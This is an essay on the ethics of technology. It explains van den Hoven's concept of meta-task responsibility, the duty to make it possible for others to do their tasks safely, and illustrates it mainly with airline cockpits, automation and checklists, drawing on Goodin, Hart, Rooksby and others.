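# Meta-task responsibilities: the duty to make it possible for others to do theirs

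## What does it mean to be responsible for a task?

In the ethics of technology, meta-task responsibility is the obligation to ensure that conditions make it possible to carry out a task without harm. The philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven named it in the 1990s. It builds on the older and simpler idea of responsibility for a task, which is easiest to see in a job with high stakes and clear roles.

An airline captain has such a job in the minutes before take-off. She must get the aircraft and everyone on board safely to the destination. She must avoid taking off too heavy for the runway, flying into a thunderstorm, running short of fuel, and braking so hard on the taxiway that a cabin attendant falls. She must also check that the tanks hold the fuel she ordered, that the co-pilot entered the right runway into the computer, that the controls move freely, and that the mechanics repaired the fault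 the last crew reported. Although nothing has gone wrong yet and nobody is to blame, it is natural to say that she is responsible for the flight.

### Looking back and looking ahead

The word "responsible" has several other uses. In *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart sorted them into role, causal, capacity and liability responsibility, using a story about a drunken sea captain. Karin Boxer analyses each sense in the story in Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew (role). He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship (causal). He was rumoured to be insane, but the doctors considered him responsible for his actions (capacity). The courts then found him responsible for his negligence and for the loss of life and property (liability).

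Role responsibility is the kind that concerns what is still to be done, and the captain had it from the moment the ship left harbour. Hart defined it as the responsibility people have when they hold a distinctive place or office in a social organisation that comes with specific duties to provide for the welfare of others or to advance the organisation's aims. He used "role" broadly enough to include two friends on a mountaineering expedition who agree that one will look after the food and the other the maps. But he did not count every duty as a responsibility. A soldier whose officer orders him to pick up a piece of litter has a duty to do it, but it would be odd to call it one of his responsibilities. Hart was unsure how to separate responsibilities from other duties, but his best guess was that responsibilities are the complex or extensive duties that need care and attention over a long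 period.

Peter Cane argues in *Role Responsibility* (2016) that in public institutions, a role's responsibilities are based on authority and power, not on physical or mental capacity. The same point applies to an airline captain, though she is not a public official. Her co-pilot may fly just as well as she does, but she is the one with the authority to refuse to depart.

Ibo van de Poel, in *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* (2015), separates the backward-looking uses into accountability, blameworthiness and liability. Suppose the aircraft runs off the end of the runway on landing. The captain is accountable in that she has to explain to investigators what she did and why. She is blameworthy if she knowingly came in much too fast. The airline may be liable to compensate the injured passengers, even if both pilots flew well. Van de Poel contrasts these three with the forward-looking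 obligation to see to it that something is the case.

### Seeing to it that something happens

That phrase, "see to it that", comes from the political philosopher Robert Goodin. Goodin, in *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy* (1995), a book that collects his essays of the preceding decade, starts from one formula for duties and responsibilities alike:

A ought to see to it that X.

A is an agent and X a state of affairs. In a duty, as Goodin uses the word, X is itself an action of A's: A does, or refrains from doing, some specific thing *a*. In a responsibility, X mentions no specific action by A. His example is a dog. If A's responsibility is that "the dog is fed", A may feed it, someone else may feed it, or the dog may help itself from the neighbours' garbage can. (Everyday English uses "duty" for both cases.)

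We can describe a pilot's task as an action ("move the landing-gear lever down") or as an outcome ("the wheels are down and locked before the aircraft touches the runway"). The difference matters if the hydraulic system has failed, because a pilot who moves the lever has then performed the action without achieving the outcome, and she still has work to do.

The outcome alone is not enough either. To see to it that X, on Goodin's account, A must at least do the following:

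1. satisfy himself that some process is at work that will bring X about;
2. check from time to time that the process is still at work and performing as expected;
3. alter or replace it when it no longer seems likely to bring X about.

For the landing gear, this means knowing how the wheels normally come down, checking the lights that confirm they have locked, and using the back-up method if a light stays dark. If a pilot never checks and the wheels come down anyway, she got the result by luck. Goodin observes that we call people irresponsible when they never troubled to see to it that X happened, even if X comes about. This is a more serious charge than failing to discharge a responsibility, which applies to anyone who fails to produce X.

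People far from any cockpit can fail in the same way. Lenk and Maring (2002), in *Responsibility and Technology*, recall three inspectors at the Long Beach factory that built the DC-10 airliner. In 1972 they approved modifications to the locking system of one aircraft's cargo door, although nobody had done the work. The aircraft, by then flying for a Turkish airline, crashed near Paris in 1974. The inspectors had stamped the form, as the procedure required, without satisfying themselves that the door would stay shut.

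A responsibility fixes the goal but leaves the means open, so the person who holds it has discretion. Sometimes only one means is available, and the responsibility then amounts in practice to a duty to use it. Goodin insists that this duty is contingent. If another way of reaching the goal turns up, the person is free to use it, and looking for one does not evade the responsibility. He adds that people can partly fulfil a responsibility, whereas they either perform a prescribed action or do not. For example, a captain who diverts around a closed airport and lands everyone unhurt in the wrong city has done most of what she was responsible for. Nobody ever fully reaches some goals, such as perfect safety, so it makes sense to judge how far a person has gone towards them.

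This also helps with the distinction that Hart could not quite draw. The soldier ordered to pick up the piece of litter has a specific action to perform and nothing to decide, whereas the captain is responsible for a result, the ship's safety, and has to work out for weeks on end what it requires.

Goodin is a utilitarian, someone who judges actions and policies by how much they benefit everyone concerned, and he presents responsibilities as the utilitarian's counterpart to duties. People who don't share his ethics can still use the analysis, because by his own account duties include the same "see to it" requirement. He holds that a person who does the right thing by accident, or under posthypnotic suggestion, has not done her duty in the fullest sense.

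### Four kinds of responsibility

*Designing for Responsibility* (Sattlegger, van den Hoven and Bharosa, 2022) studies an algorithm that the Dutch tax authority used to look for benefit fraud. The paper turns Goodin's remarks into a list. Its first four entries are as follows.

| Kind | The obligation | A cockpit example |
|---|---|---|
| Task responsibility | To see to it that some outcome X comes about | The captain sees to it that the aircraft reaches its destination |
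| Negative task responsibility | To see to it that bringing X about does no harm | She flies around a storm, though the straight route would be quicker |
| Self-monitoring responsibility | To satisfy oneself that some process will produce X, to check it, and to correct or replace it | She confirms that the autopilot is levelling off at the right height, and takes over by hand if it is not |
| Supervisory responsibility | To see to it that other people do certain things or leave them undone | She makes sure that the co-pilot completes the checklist and does not start the take-off run without clearance |

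The second entry is narrower than Goodin's original. He used "negative task responsibility" for the duty everyone has at all times to make sure they don't harm others, while Sattlegger and colleagues tie it to a particular task. Their version suits a cockpit better, because the pressure to cause harm there often comes from the task itself: the schedule, the waiting passengers, the wish to land at the planned destination. The third entry, which Goodin called "self-supervisory", is the "seeing to it" inside each of the others and hardly a separate job. For example, a captain who supervises a co-pilot must also check now and then that her supervision is working.

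Goodin argued in *Apportioning Responsibilities* (1987) that blame for a harm depends in good part on whose task it was to prevent it. He imagined a child who dies of neglect after a bitter divorce. The neighbours watched the neglect for a long time. The Health Visitor, a public official whose work includes calling on families to check on infants, never came. If negligence depended only on how probable and how grave the harm was, the neighbours would be more to blame, since they saw more and could have prevented more. Yet he thought most of us hold the Health Visitor more responsible, because detecting neglect was her job and not theirs. The case rests on intuition, and a reader who finds the neighbours' conduct more shocking will give it less weight. Goodin also observed, more convincingly, that people deserve less blame the less clear it was at the time that the task was theirs. A security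 guard who had good reason to think a colleague was searching a certain corridor has a better excuse for missing a bomb there than one who merely thought a bomb unlikely. This gives airlines a reason to settle before every flight which pilot is watching what.

### Having a task and having an obligation

Adolf Eichmann's task in the Nazi state was to organise the transport of Jews to the concentration camps. In a purely descriptive sense, one could say that he was responsible for making the transports run effectively. As van de Poel points out, it does not follow that he had a moral obligation to do so. Since the transports served a plan of extermination, he may even have had an obligation to prevent them from running effectively.

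A task is thus a fact about who has to do what within an organisation, and an obligation needs some further ground. Sattlegger and colleagues suggest reading every "ought" as relative to a particular standard, such as the contract, criminal law or the moral point of view. Lenk and Maring hold that people have a universal moral responsibility to fulfil their contracts and roles, so long as this does not contradict an overriding moral norm. For nearly everything a pilot does, role and morality require the same thing. They conflict when, for example, a manager presses a captain to leave with ice on the wings. She then has the task of departing on time but no moral obligation to do it.

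### When is it fair to hold someone responsible?

If the flight ends badly, whether it is fair to blame the captain depends on conditions that are easiest to find by considering excuses such as "I didn't know" and "I had no choice". Sattlegger and colleagues draw three conditions from a literature that, they acknowledge, has no agreed list. The captain must be a moral agent, able to act intentionally and grasp the moral significance of what she does. She must have freedom and control, so that she acts without coercion and the decision is really hers. She must also know enough to be aware of what her action or inaction will lead to. Ignorance does not excuse her if it results from negligence, such as not knowing about a storm because she skipped the weather briefing.

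Davis (2010), in *Ain't No One Here But Us Social Forces*, a paper on the responsibility of engineers, doubts that such conditions are strictly necessary. He discusses a common list of four, which adds causation, and questions all of them. He argues that a bystander who lets a child drown when she could easily have saved it does not cause the death, since the child would have drowned without her there, but we still blame her. When his four-year-old son broke a promise, Davis held the boy responsible without taking him for a competent adult. The law also makes employers pay for their employees' faults. These are fair points against causation and full competence, but they are weaker against knowledge and control, the two conditions that most often fail in a cockpit. We blame the bystander because she knew the child was drowning and was able to help, and an employer who pays for someone else's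 fault need not be blameworthy.

It is harder to explain how anyone can be responsible for an outcome she only partly controls. Adams (2014), in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, holds that a ship's captain has a responsibility to get the ship and those on board safely to their destination, "not just to try to do so". Yet van de Poel and Sand note that many philosophers share the everyday assumption that we cannot be responsible for things beyond our control. These views mostly stop conflicting once we separate responsibility for a future outcome from blame for a past one. Before the voyage, safe arrival is the captain's task, even though a freak storm could prevent it. After a shipwreck, how much blame she deserves depends on what she could have known and done.

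Control matters before the voyage too. Someone who cannot inspect or change a process cannot see to it in Goodin's sense, however willing she is. A pilot needs more than the philosophers' three conditions. To fulfil a duty and answer for it, a person needs knowledge, control, ability, authority and time, which are called enabling conditions here. Much of this depends on the people and machines around her.

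### The cockpit

Most airliners have two pilots. The captain commands the aircraft and has the final say. The co-pilot, or first officer, is qualified to fly the same aircraft and takes over if the captain falls ill. On each flight, regardless of rank, one of them is the pilot flying, who controls the aircraft's path by hand or through the automation. The other is the pilot monitoring, who watches the instruments and the flight path, usually handles the radio, and speaks up when something looks wrong. They often swap roles for the next flight, so a captain may well spend a flight monitoring her junior colleague while remaining in command.

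The autopilot steers the aircraft along a path the pilots have chosen, which may be just a height and a heading or the whole programmed route. Pilots can normally disconnect the autopilot by pressing a button on their controls.

A flight-control computer has a different job. On "fly-by-wire" aircraft such as the Airbus A320, the pilot's stick sends electrical signals to several of these computers, which move the control surfaces, the hinged panels on the wings and tail that make the aircraft climb, bank and turn. The computers keep working when the autopilot is off, so even when a pilot flies by hand, the pilot's commands pass through software. That software can stop or resist commands that would take the aircraft outside safe limits, which engineers call envelope protection. On the Boeing 737, an older design, cables and hydraulics connect the pilots' controls to the main surfaces, while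 flight-control computers run the autopilot and make some automatic adjustments of their own.

Crews also use checklists, whose wording and order designers choose with some care. Normal checklists are for fixed stages of every flight, such as starting the engines, taking off and landing. Emergency checklists, which airlines often call "non-normal", are for events such as an engine fire or a loss of cabin pressure. Pilots find the emergency checklists in a handbook or on a screen, but for a few emergencies they must know the first steps by heart, because a person at high altitude without cabin pressure may have well under a minute of clear thinking left.

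## What is a meta-task responsibility, and what problem was it meant to solve?

Jeroen van den Hoven introduced meta-task responsibility to solve a problem about people who act on information from computers and cannot check it. If the information is wrong and people die, the person at the controls has helped cause their deaths, but it is far from clear that she is to blame. He set out the problem in "Moral Responsibility, Public Office and Information Technology" (1998), a chapter in a handbook on public administration. Rooksby (2009), in *How to be a responsible slave*, reconstructs his argument and criticises most of it. She counts pilots and control-tower workers among the people the problem concerns.

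These people can do more with computers than without them. In very thick fog, for example, airliners can land only because the autopilot follows radio beams more steadily than a pilot could by hand. Van den Hoven, in *Moral Responsibilities for Systems Development*, calls this "epistemic empowerment", because computers improve human reasoning and decisions. But he thinks it has a moral drawback. Immanuel Kant held that everyone ought to think for himself, and John Stuart Mill that our understanding should be our own. People with powerful tools may reach a point where "their cognitive reach exceeds their moral grasp", and they act on conclusions that they cannot think through for themselves or explain afterwards.

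### The argument for "epistemic enslavement"

Van den Hoven starts from an idea in the philosopher John Hardwig's paper "Epistemic Dependence" (1985). A person is epistemically dependent on an expert when she has good reason to accept what the expert holds true but cannot assess it herself. Hardwig gives the example of his own belief in Einstein's theory of relativity. He cannot check the physics, but he has good reason to believe that physicists have good reasons for it. His belief is not irrational, and it would be odder for him to reject the theory without any grounds of his own.

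Van den Hoven considers cases in which a computer takes the expert's place. Rooksby defines an expert information system as one or more computers that store, generate and retrieve information for people to use in making decisions. Some also recommend what to do. An airliner's map display, for example, shows the pilots their position, which a computer works out from satellite and radio signals. The display is nearly always right, so the pilots have good reason to accept it, but in cloud they cannot check it by looking out of the window.

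The problem arises only if the person is dependent and also works in what van den Hoven calls an epistemic niche, a workplace that meets four conditions. The table shows how a night approach among mountains could meet them.

| Condition | What it means | On the approach |
|---|---|---|
| Inscrutability | Nobody can follow everything that the computers are doing | The pilots see a position on the map but not the calculations behind it |
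| Pressure | The person has to decide, has very little time, and cannot get expertise from outside | The aircraft covers a kilometre about every fourteen seconds, and the engineers who wrote the software are out of reach |
| Error | The computers may be wrong | The stored map may have a radio beacon in the wrong place |
| Opacity | For these reasons, the usual ways of finding out whether an expert is reliable do not work | The pilots cannot question the computer, and a second computer may use the same map |

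Van den Hoven lists several sources of error. The designers may have misunderstood the part of the world that the system has to deal with. The system may be brittle, meaning it fails abruptly in situations slightly different from those its designers had in mind. Programmers make mistakes, and neither testing nor mathematical proof catches all of them. When engineers connect several systems, the combination may behave in ways that nobody predicted.

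Someone who depends on a system in this way, and works in a niche that includes it, is "epistemically enslaved" to it. From there the argument continues as follows:

1. She does not know the grounds on which the claims she accepts are true, so she lacks intellectual autonomy.
2. Without intellectual autonomy, she cannot decide for herself what to do, and she cannot fully justify her actions to others.
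3. Deciding for oneself and accounting for one's actions are part of what it is to be a morally autonomous person.
4. She is therefore not morally responsible for a disaster that results from her use of the system.

When a human expert gives bad advice, we can ask whether the expert was careless. A computer can't be morally responsible, so van den Hoven worried that there might be no one responsible when the bad advice comes from a computer.

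### Is the user really a slave?

Rooksby replies that this kind of dependence is ordinary. She writes that, by van den Hoven's standards, one could call her a slave to her mechanic, to the people who made her power tools and even to her own glasses. She can rarely cross-examine the experts behind these things, any of whom may have made a mistake. She also thinks that opacity adds nothing to the other conditions, which leaves everyday dependence plus time pressure, a combination common at work and elsewhere. If it abolished responsibility, people would be responsible for far less than we normally suppose. She doesn't think it matters much that the expert is a machine. When a power tool breaks and injures someone, whether its maker is to blame depends on the circumstances, and the same is true of software.

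This shows that dependence alone is no excuse, but it is a weaker objection when dependence is combined with pressure. A driver who doubts her mechanic can take the car to another garage tomorrow. Most scientists can also check a doubtful source before they rely on it, although van den Hoven (1999), in *Ethics, Social epistemics, Electronic communication and Scientific research*, extended his worry to them, arguing that information on the web may be unreliable. Pilots on an approach have no time for such checks. Time pressure is only one of van den Hoven's conditions, but his argument depends mostly on it.

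Rooksby considers another objection more important. On her reading, van den Hoven holds that training leaves users no choice but to believe what the system shows them. She grants that people cannot simply choose their beliefs, but she denies that a display can force a belief on anyone. For example, a driver usually believes her petrol gauge, with good reason, but she can still come to doubt it.

Here Rooksby uses a distinction that the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen drew in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). To believe something is to feel that it is true, while to accept it is to decide to use it as a premise in reasoning and action, whether or not one believes it. For example, an air traffic controller might see an aircraft heading towards a runway that her computer shows as clear. She may believe that the runway is not clear and yet accept that it is, because the system is generally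 far more reliable than she is. If a disaster follows, she can argue that it was reasonable to defer to the system, but not that she had no choice.

Rooksby seems to be right about the psychology, but a pilot in cloud cannot check by looking out of a window, as the controller can. Her sense of balance can badly mislead her there, so instructors teach her to trust the instruments over it. Whether she believes a false reading or merely accepts it makes no difference to the passengers, but it does change what she has to answer for. She may be unable to explain why a reading was correct, but she can explain why she relied on it, provided she has had a chance to find out how reliable the instrument is.

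Users also often keep some discretion over what to do. Van den Hoven discusses a case in which French police officers shot and killed the driver of a car that their computer wrongly listed as stolen. Rooksby supposes that the officers could not help believing the computer, but they had no instructions from it, and she assumes that they had less deadly ways to respond. She then applies the philosopher Ronald Milo's test, under which ignorance excuses a person only if she could not have avoided the act given her ignorance, and if nobody could reasonably have expected her to avoid the ignorance. The officers could have avoided the shooting even while believing the car stolen, so they are responsible for it, even if they are not responsible for the false belief.

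This is her most convincing objection, and it also applies easily to aviation. Suppose a faulty sensor reports smoke in the cargo hold. The crew cannot go and look, so they are right to treat the fire as real. But if they land on a motorway when there is a long runway a few minutes away, they cannot blame the sensor. The objection is weaker where the system leaves the user less choice. If a cockpit alarm signals that the crew must climb at once to avoid high ground, they have no sensible alternative, and Rooksby accepts that in such cases there may be no real choice. She claims only that "epistemic enslavement" does not mark the point where users' responsibility stops, not that users are always responsible.

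### What is left of the argument

In his summary of the problem, van den Hoven separates limitations in how users acquire their beliefs from limitations in the resources they have for justifying them. Cohen's distinction addresses only how users acquire beliefs. Sattlegger and colleagues, who include van den Hoven, put more weight on justification. An operator who depends on a system has no independent reasons with which to contest its output, so she cannot morally justify departing from it when she has to decide.

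Pozzi, Buijsman and van den Hoven (2025), in *Harmful epistemic dependence on medical machine learning and its moral implications*, develop this version for hospitals. They say that a clinician's dependence becomes harmful when she is morally obliged to follow a recommendation because she cannot assess it on the spot. Ignoring it would mean taking a risk with the patient that she could not justify at the time. She does not have to believe the recommendation, and may be obliged to follow it despite serious doubts.

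That is a better argument than the original, but the obligation to comply has limits. Suppose the controller thinks a runway is blocked, the computer reports that it is clear, and the computer is right in 99 out of 100 such disagreements. The runway is probably clear, but she should still call off the landing, because a one per cent chance of a collision that could kill hundreds of people is far too high. Telling the crew to climb away and try again would use only a few minutes and some fuel. The right decision depends on the consequences of each mistake as well as on which source is more reliable, and a user can often judge those consequences without understanding the system.

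The argument shows, then, that how well such users can exercise their responsibility under pressure depends on earlier events, such as whether anyone tested the system properly and whether the users learned how it fails. It does not show that they have no responsibility. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper about people who work with robot swarms in emergencies, reaches a similar position by a different argument. It holds that responsible operators need to work within systems that sustain their capacity to respond, and it rejects the idea that they must be able to oversee everything.

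### The definition

Van den Hoven's solution was to make the earlier period part of the job. As Rooksby quotes the definition, it has two clauses. In slightly simpler words, a person A has a meta-task responsibility concerning X if A ought to see to it that

1. conditions make it possible to see to it that X comes about, and
2. conditions make it possible to see to it that nobody comes to harm in the process.

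The clauses correspond to the task responsibility and the negative task responsibility. To see why both are necessary, suppose that an aircraft's weather radar fails before a night flight through a region of thunderstorms. The captain can still fly to the destination and will probably arrive. But she cannot spot the storms in the dark, so she cannot see to it that she avoids them. She can do the task but not safely, so she should have the radar repaired or choose another route.

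The definition requires that it be possible *to see to it* that X comes about, which is stronger than requiring that X be possible. Almost anything is possible with enough luck, but in Goodin's sense nobody sees to a result by luck. If a captain could find the runway only by guessing, a safe landing would be possible, but she could not see to it that the plane landed safely.

Van den Hoven meant to fill the gap by holding that anyone who takes on a task also takes on the meta-task responsibility that goes with it. Suppose a captain follows a false map display and says afterwards that she had no way to check it during the approach. Even if that is true, we can still ask what she did before the flight to find out how reliable the display was and how she would notice if it failed. Her dependence on the display is then a partial excuse at best. In the same way, we already blame a driver who falls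 asleep at the wheel for setting off exhausted, even though she could not steer while she was asleep.

Under Milo's test, the French officers lost their excuse because they could have acted differently despite their ignorance. A meta-task responsibility affects the other half of the test, whether anyone could reasonably have expected the person to avoid the ignorance. If learning about the system in advance was part of her job, the answer will more often be yes.

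Sattlegger and colleagues quote a rule from van den Hoven's earlier work on how much someone in the pilot's position should do. People who know that they will have to rely on a system under such conditions should first inquire whether it is acceptable, and their effort should be in proportion to the harm they could expect if the system proved inadequate. A pilot should therefore put much more effort into learning how the height display can fail than into learning about the cabin-temperature display. She has time to do this when she is not on final approach. Rooksby makes the general point that most people who work in epistemic niches are in them for only part of their working hours.

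The rule has an obvious limit, since no amount of diligence will enable a pilot to find a programming error that the manufacturer's own engineers missed. (This is one reason why Rooksby thinks that much of the duty falls on the organisation as a whole.)

Taken literally, the definition also leads to an infinite regress. If every responsibility brings with it a responsibility for its conditions, then the captain must see to it that she can see to it that she can land safely, and so on. In practice the regress causes few problems, because the same few steps usually meet several of these responsibilities at once. Studying the aircraft manual prepares her for the landing and also teaches her which other preparations she needs. But she eventually reaches a condition that she cannot bring about herself, since she can study the manual only if somebody has written it and included what she needs to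 know.

### The people around her

The two-clause definition mentions only A, who may be the person with the task. Sattlegger and colleagues also give a wider version. If A has a task responsibility for X, then "relevant others and A himself" must make sure that A can see to it that X is done. They must also not do anything that would prevent A from doing so.

The paper's example is a person who has to make the correct payments on Friday. Before then, she and the relevant others must ensure, as far as possible, that she will be able to. Suppose she is a clerk who pays the wages at a small company. By Thursday she needs a list of the employees' hours from the shift supervisors, the manager's authorisation for the total, and a working password, which she can renew herself. The computer department need not do anything for her, but it must not shut down the payment system for maintenance on Friday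 afternoon.

If the wages do not arrive, the reason matters:

- If she forgot to renew her password, she neglected her own meta-task responsibility.
- If the computer department shut the system down although it knew about the deadline, it breached its duty not to obstruct her.
- If everything was ready and she simply went home early, everyone met their meta-task responsibilities, and she failed in the task itself.
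- If a storm cut off the electricity to the whole town, perhaps nobody did anything wrong. The duty holds only as far as it is possible to meet it.

Since the payments have to be correct, she also needs a way to notice mistakes. Late on Friday, with two hundred payments on the screen, she can do little except trust the software that calculated them. On Wednesday she could have worked out ten of them by hand and compared the results. That might well have revealed that the software was using last year's tax rates, though it would not have proved the other 190 right.

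The wider duty predates 2022. Sattlegger and colleagues refer to van den Hoven's earlier text for the Friday example and quote his view that designers should not "make it impossible for them to live up to their obligations as users". His own abstract for *Moral Responsibilities for Systems Development* already applies meta-task responsibility to both users and information-technology professionals. The main change is in emphasis. As Rooksby presents it, the early argument was about whether a user could excuse herself by pointing to the computer. The 2022 paper applies the idea to the Dutch benefits scandal and places the main duty on the developers and senior managers who decided what the user would be able to know and do.

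The paper's version is also more demanding, because Sattlegger and colleagues add that the user should be able to do the work "while retaining her status as a morally autonomous person". An aircraft might land itself perfectly, but only after the captain presses a button to confirm that the approach is safe, which she has no information to judge. She would have confirmed something she could not assess, and if something ever went wrong, people would ask her why she pressed the button. On this version of the duty, the designers have failed her even if every landing is safe.

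In his later introduction to the essay collection *Designing in Ethics*, van den Hoven goes further and asks how we can design technologies, institutions and incentives "so as to enable users to do what they ought to do". The conditions that enable people to do this need not be part of the technology itself. In *Ethics of AI*, Buijsman, Klenk and van den Hoven discuss Uber, whose software raised prices whenever demand rose, including when people were trying to get away from an attack. The company solved this by setting up a control room where a person could switch off the price rises, rather than by improving the software. Response times were a problem at first. The person in the control room needs the authority to intervene and must hear about the emergency in time to use it.

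Van den Hoven (2017) argues for a related principle in *Ethics for the Digital Age*. Sometimes we cannot meet all our obligations at once, such as protecting both privacy and security. If an innovation could let us meet them all later, he argues, we have an obligation to innovate now. He calls this a second-order obligation because it concerns making it possible to fulfil other obligations. It has the same structure as the Friday example, in which people must act on Wednesday so that the clerk can do her duty two days later. However, it is less clear who must act, since the principle refers only to "we".

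Van den Hoven adds that this obligation does not follow the usual principle that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what she cannot do. He means that we may have a duty to look for an innovation even though we cannot be sure of finding one. That seems better described as a duty to try, which we can fulfil even if the search fails.

### Making it possible and making sure

Supervisory and meta-task responsibilities are easy to confuse, because both can require one person to attend to another person's work. Written out, they differ by one word:

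- Supervisory responsibility: A must see to it that B sees to it that X.
- Meta-task responsibility: A must see to it that B *can* see to it that X.

Suppose an airline manager is in charge of pilots who must complete the landing checklist before they descend below a certain height. The manager gives them a short, clear checklist, trains them to use it, and arranges the procedures so that they have a quiet minute for it. But he never finds out whether they use it, and after a few months many crews have stopped. He has met his meta-task responsibility, since the pilots could easily have completed the checklist, but he has failed in his supervisory responsibility.

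Now imagine he sends observers on flights and reprimands anyone who leaves out an item. Every crew completes the checklist, but it is so long that both pilots have to look down at it when one of them should be watching for other aircraft. The manager has met his supervisory responsibility by making sure the crews complete the checklist. But he has breached his meta-task responsibility, because he has not made it possible for them to do so without creating a danger.

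A manager who gets the pilots to complete the checklist has not necessarily made it possible for them to do so. If they complete it, then they were able to, but the manager may not be the reason. For example, the printed checklist might be illegible at night, and the pilots might be using copies they made themselves. The fact that they complete it also doesn't show that they could do so safely.

Rooksby describes van den Hoven's meta-task responsibilities as a kind of supervisory responsibility, and she thinks organisations do best to treat them that way. Sattlegger and colleagues list the two separately. The checklist example supports this separation, because the manager meets the supervisory duty by observing and correcting the pilots, and the meta-task duty by improving the checklist and allowing more time for it.

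*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a philosophical paper about people who delegate work to AI agents, similarly separates the obligations of three parties. The company that provides a system must make it possible to oversee, the organisation that deploys it must assign someone competent to oversee it, and the person who delegates the work must specify, monitor and refine the conditions under which the agent acts. According to the paper, these obligations have separate grounds and are fulfilled in different ways.

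The difference is clearest when A and B are the same person. Saying that a captain must see to it that she sees to it that the aircraft lands safely adds almost nothing to her duties. But if she must see to it that she *can* do so, she has more to do, some of it long before the flight, such as going to bed early when she has to take off at dawn.

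## Why would anyone owe others the conditions for doing their duty?

A captain should obviously go to bed early before a dawn flight so that she can do her duty. It is less obvious why her employer, or an engineer she has never met, should also have to help make that possible. Philosophers have offered several reasons, but some support much less than a duty to help her.

An invented case makes the reasons easier to compare. An airline's manual lists twelve checks that the pilot monitoring must complete on every approach to a certain airport. Each takes ten seconds to do properly, so the whole list takes 120 seconds. She cannot begin until the aircraft passes a radio beacon, where the pilot flying changes several settings, and she must finish before it descends below 1,000 feet. At the speed the manual prescribes, that leaves her 90 seconds. Climbing away and trying again would leave her the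 same 90 seconds. Each check occasionally catches a mistake, and the airline disciplines pilots who skip any.

### "Ought" implies "can"

It seems natural to start from this familiar principle. Applied to the pilot, it gives the following argument:

1. If a person ought to do something, she can do it.
2. The pilot cannot complete 120 seconds of checks in 90 seconds.
3. Therefore, it is not the case that she ought to complete them.

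The conclusion applies only to the pilot. Her duty lapses, the airline doesn't have to change anything, and the passengers land with three checks undone. We can't repair the argument by insisting that she has the duty, because premise 1 would then imply that she already has the ability.

"Ought implies can" does not even excuse her from any particular check, because she can do each of the twelve. To find anything wrong with the list as a whole, we need another principle, which philosophers call agglomeration: if a person ought to do A and ought to do B, she ought to do both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* shows that the two principles together rule out genuine moral dilemmas, in which a person ought to do each of two things and can do either but not both. Agglomeration implies that she ought to do both, and "ought implies can" then implies that she can, which contradicts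 the assumption that she cannot.

Philosophers who conclude that there are no such dilemmas often say that the duty is to choose among the options. Someone who can save only one of two drowning swimmers does nothing wrong by saving just one, and the pilot likewise ought to do nine of the twelve checks, whichever nine she chooses. Those who think dilemmas are real reject one of the two principles and hold that the pilot fails in a duty whatever she does. Neither view places any duty on the people who wrote the list.

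### Marcus's principle

The logician Ruth Barcan Marcus thought that dilemmas were real but did not make morality inconsistent. In "Moral Dilemmas and Consistency" (1980), she counted a set of rules as consistent if people could obey all of them in some possible world. The airline's list passes this test because the aircraft descends more slowly in some possible world. But McConnell observes in *Interpersonal Moral Conflicts* (1988) that this is no comfort to someone who faces a dilemma in this world.

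Marcus also proposed a second-order principle that we should act so that, whenever we ought to do each of two things, we can do both. Greenspan (1983) reads this as directing an agent to avoid situations where duties conflict. For example, nobody should promise to be in two places at noon.

Van den Hoven, Lokhorst and van de Poel (2012), in *Engineering and the Problem of Moral Overload*, base the obligation to innovate on this principle. They take the term "moral overload" from the economist Timur Kuran. A person is morally overloaded when every option open to her falls short of at least one of her values. She may still choose the best option, but she is left with a "moral residue" of regret or guilt about the duty she left undone, which gives her a motive to prevent the same conflict from happening again. One of their examples is someone who feels obliged to go to the neighbours' house-warming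 party but also has to look after a baby. The invention of the baby monitor lets him do both.

They also show how Marcus's principle is related to "ought implies can". If O stands for "it ought to be that" and M for "it is possible that", we can write:

- "Ought" implies "can": OA → MA
- The second-order principle: O(OA → MA)

The paper accepts the upper formula when M means logical possibility, but not when it means what is physically or economically possible. Plenty of things that ought to happen are too expensive or need tools that nobody has. The lower formula means that there *ought* to be no such gap between duty and ability, so a gap is something to put right. (It covers duties one at a time. Getting from there to Marcus's own wording, which covers duties together, takes agglomeration, so some believers in dilemmas will not follow.)

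In the airline case, the argument goes as follows:

1. One ought to act so that one can do everything one ought to do.
2. The pilot ought to do twelve checks and cannot do them all.
3. Therefore, the pilot ought to do something about it.

She might report the problem or ask for a different route. But "one" refers to the same person throughout Marcus's principle, so the principle requires nothing of the airline. Van den Hoven, Lokhorst and van de Poel nevertheless apply it to engineers, who should design things so that "others (users or clients) can do what ought to be done". They equate this with meta-task responsibility. To derive this from Marcus's principle, they need the further premise that anyone who ought to keep their own duties possible to fulfil ought to do the same for other people's.

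There are good reasons to doubt that premise. McConnell imagines two parents, Sally and Frank, who have each promised a daughter the same kind of doll for her birthday tomorrow, but the only shop in town that sells them has one left. Either parent can keep the promise, but not both. McConnell argues that agglomeration does not apply to such cases, because "ought" applies to things somebody can decide to do, and nobody can decide on Sally's purchase and Frank's together. Nor does it seem that Frank must leave the doll so that Sally can do her duty. *What Do We Have to Lose*, a paper on moral technologies, gives another example. Jaap believes he is obliged to attend a protest in the United States, but he cannot afford the flight. He may be right about his obligation even if nobody owes him a ticket.

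Weaker versions of the premise are more plausible. McConnell cites the philosopher Kurt Baier's rule that nobody can be morally *required* to prevent another person from doing what she is morally required to do. The claim that nobody is *allowed* to prevent her, at least without a good reason, is stronger, and the claim that somebody must help her is stronger still. A ban on preventing her is enough to condemn the airline, because its own manual sets both the list and the speed. But if she had run out of time only because of an unexpected tailwind, nobody would have prevented her from doing her duty, and a duty to help her would need a different justification.

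Another option is to change "one" to "we". Marino (2001), in *Moral dilemmas, collective responsibility, and moral progress*, defends an account like Marcus's against the objection that, if dilemmas are real, we have to blame people who have done their best. Collective responsibility is an important part of this defence. Following Marino, Van den Hoven, Lokhorst and van de Poel hold that we are collectively responsible for creating circumstances in which we can live by our obligations. On this view the airline shares the responsibility, but it remains unsettled who should rewrite the manual.

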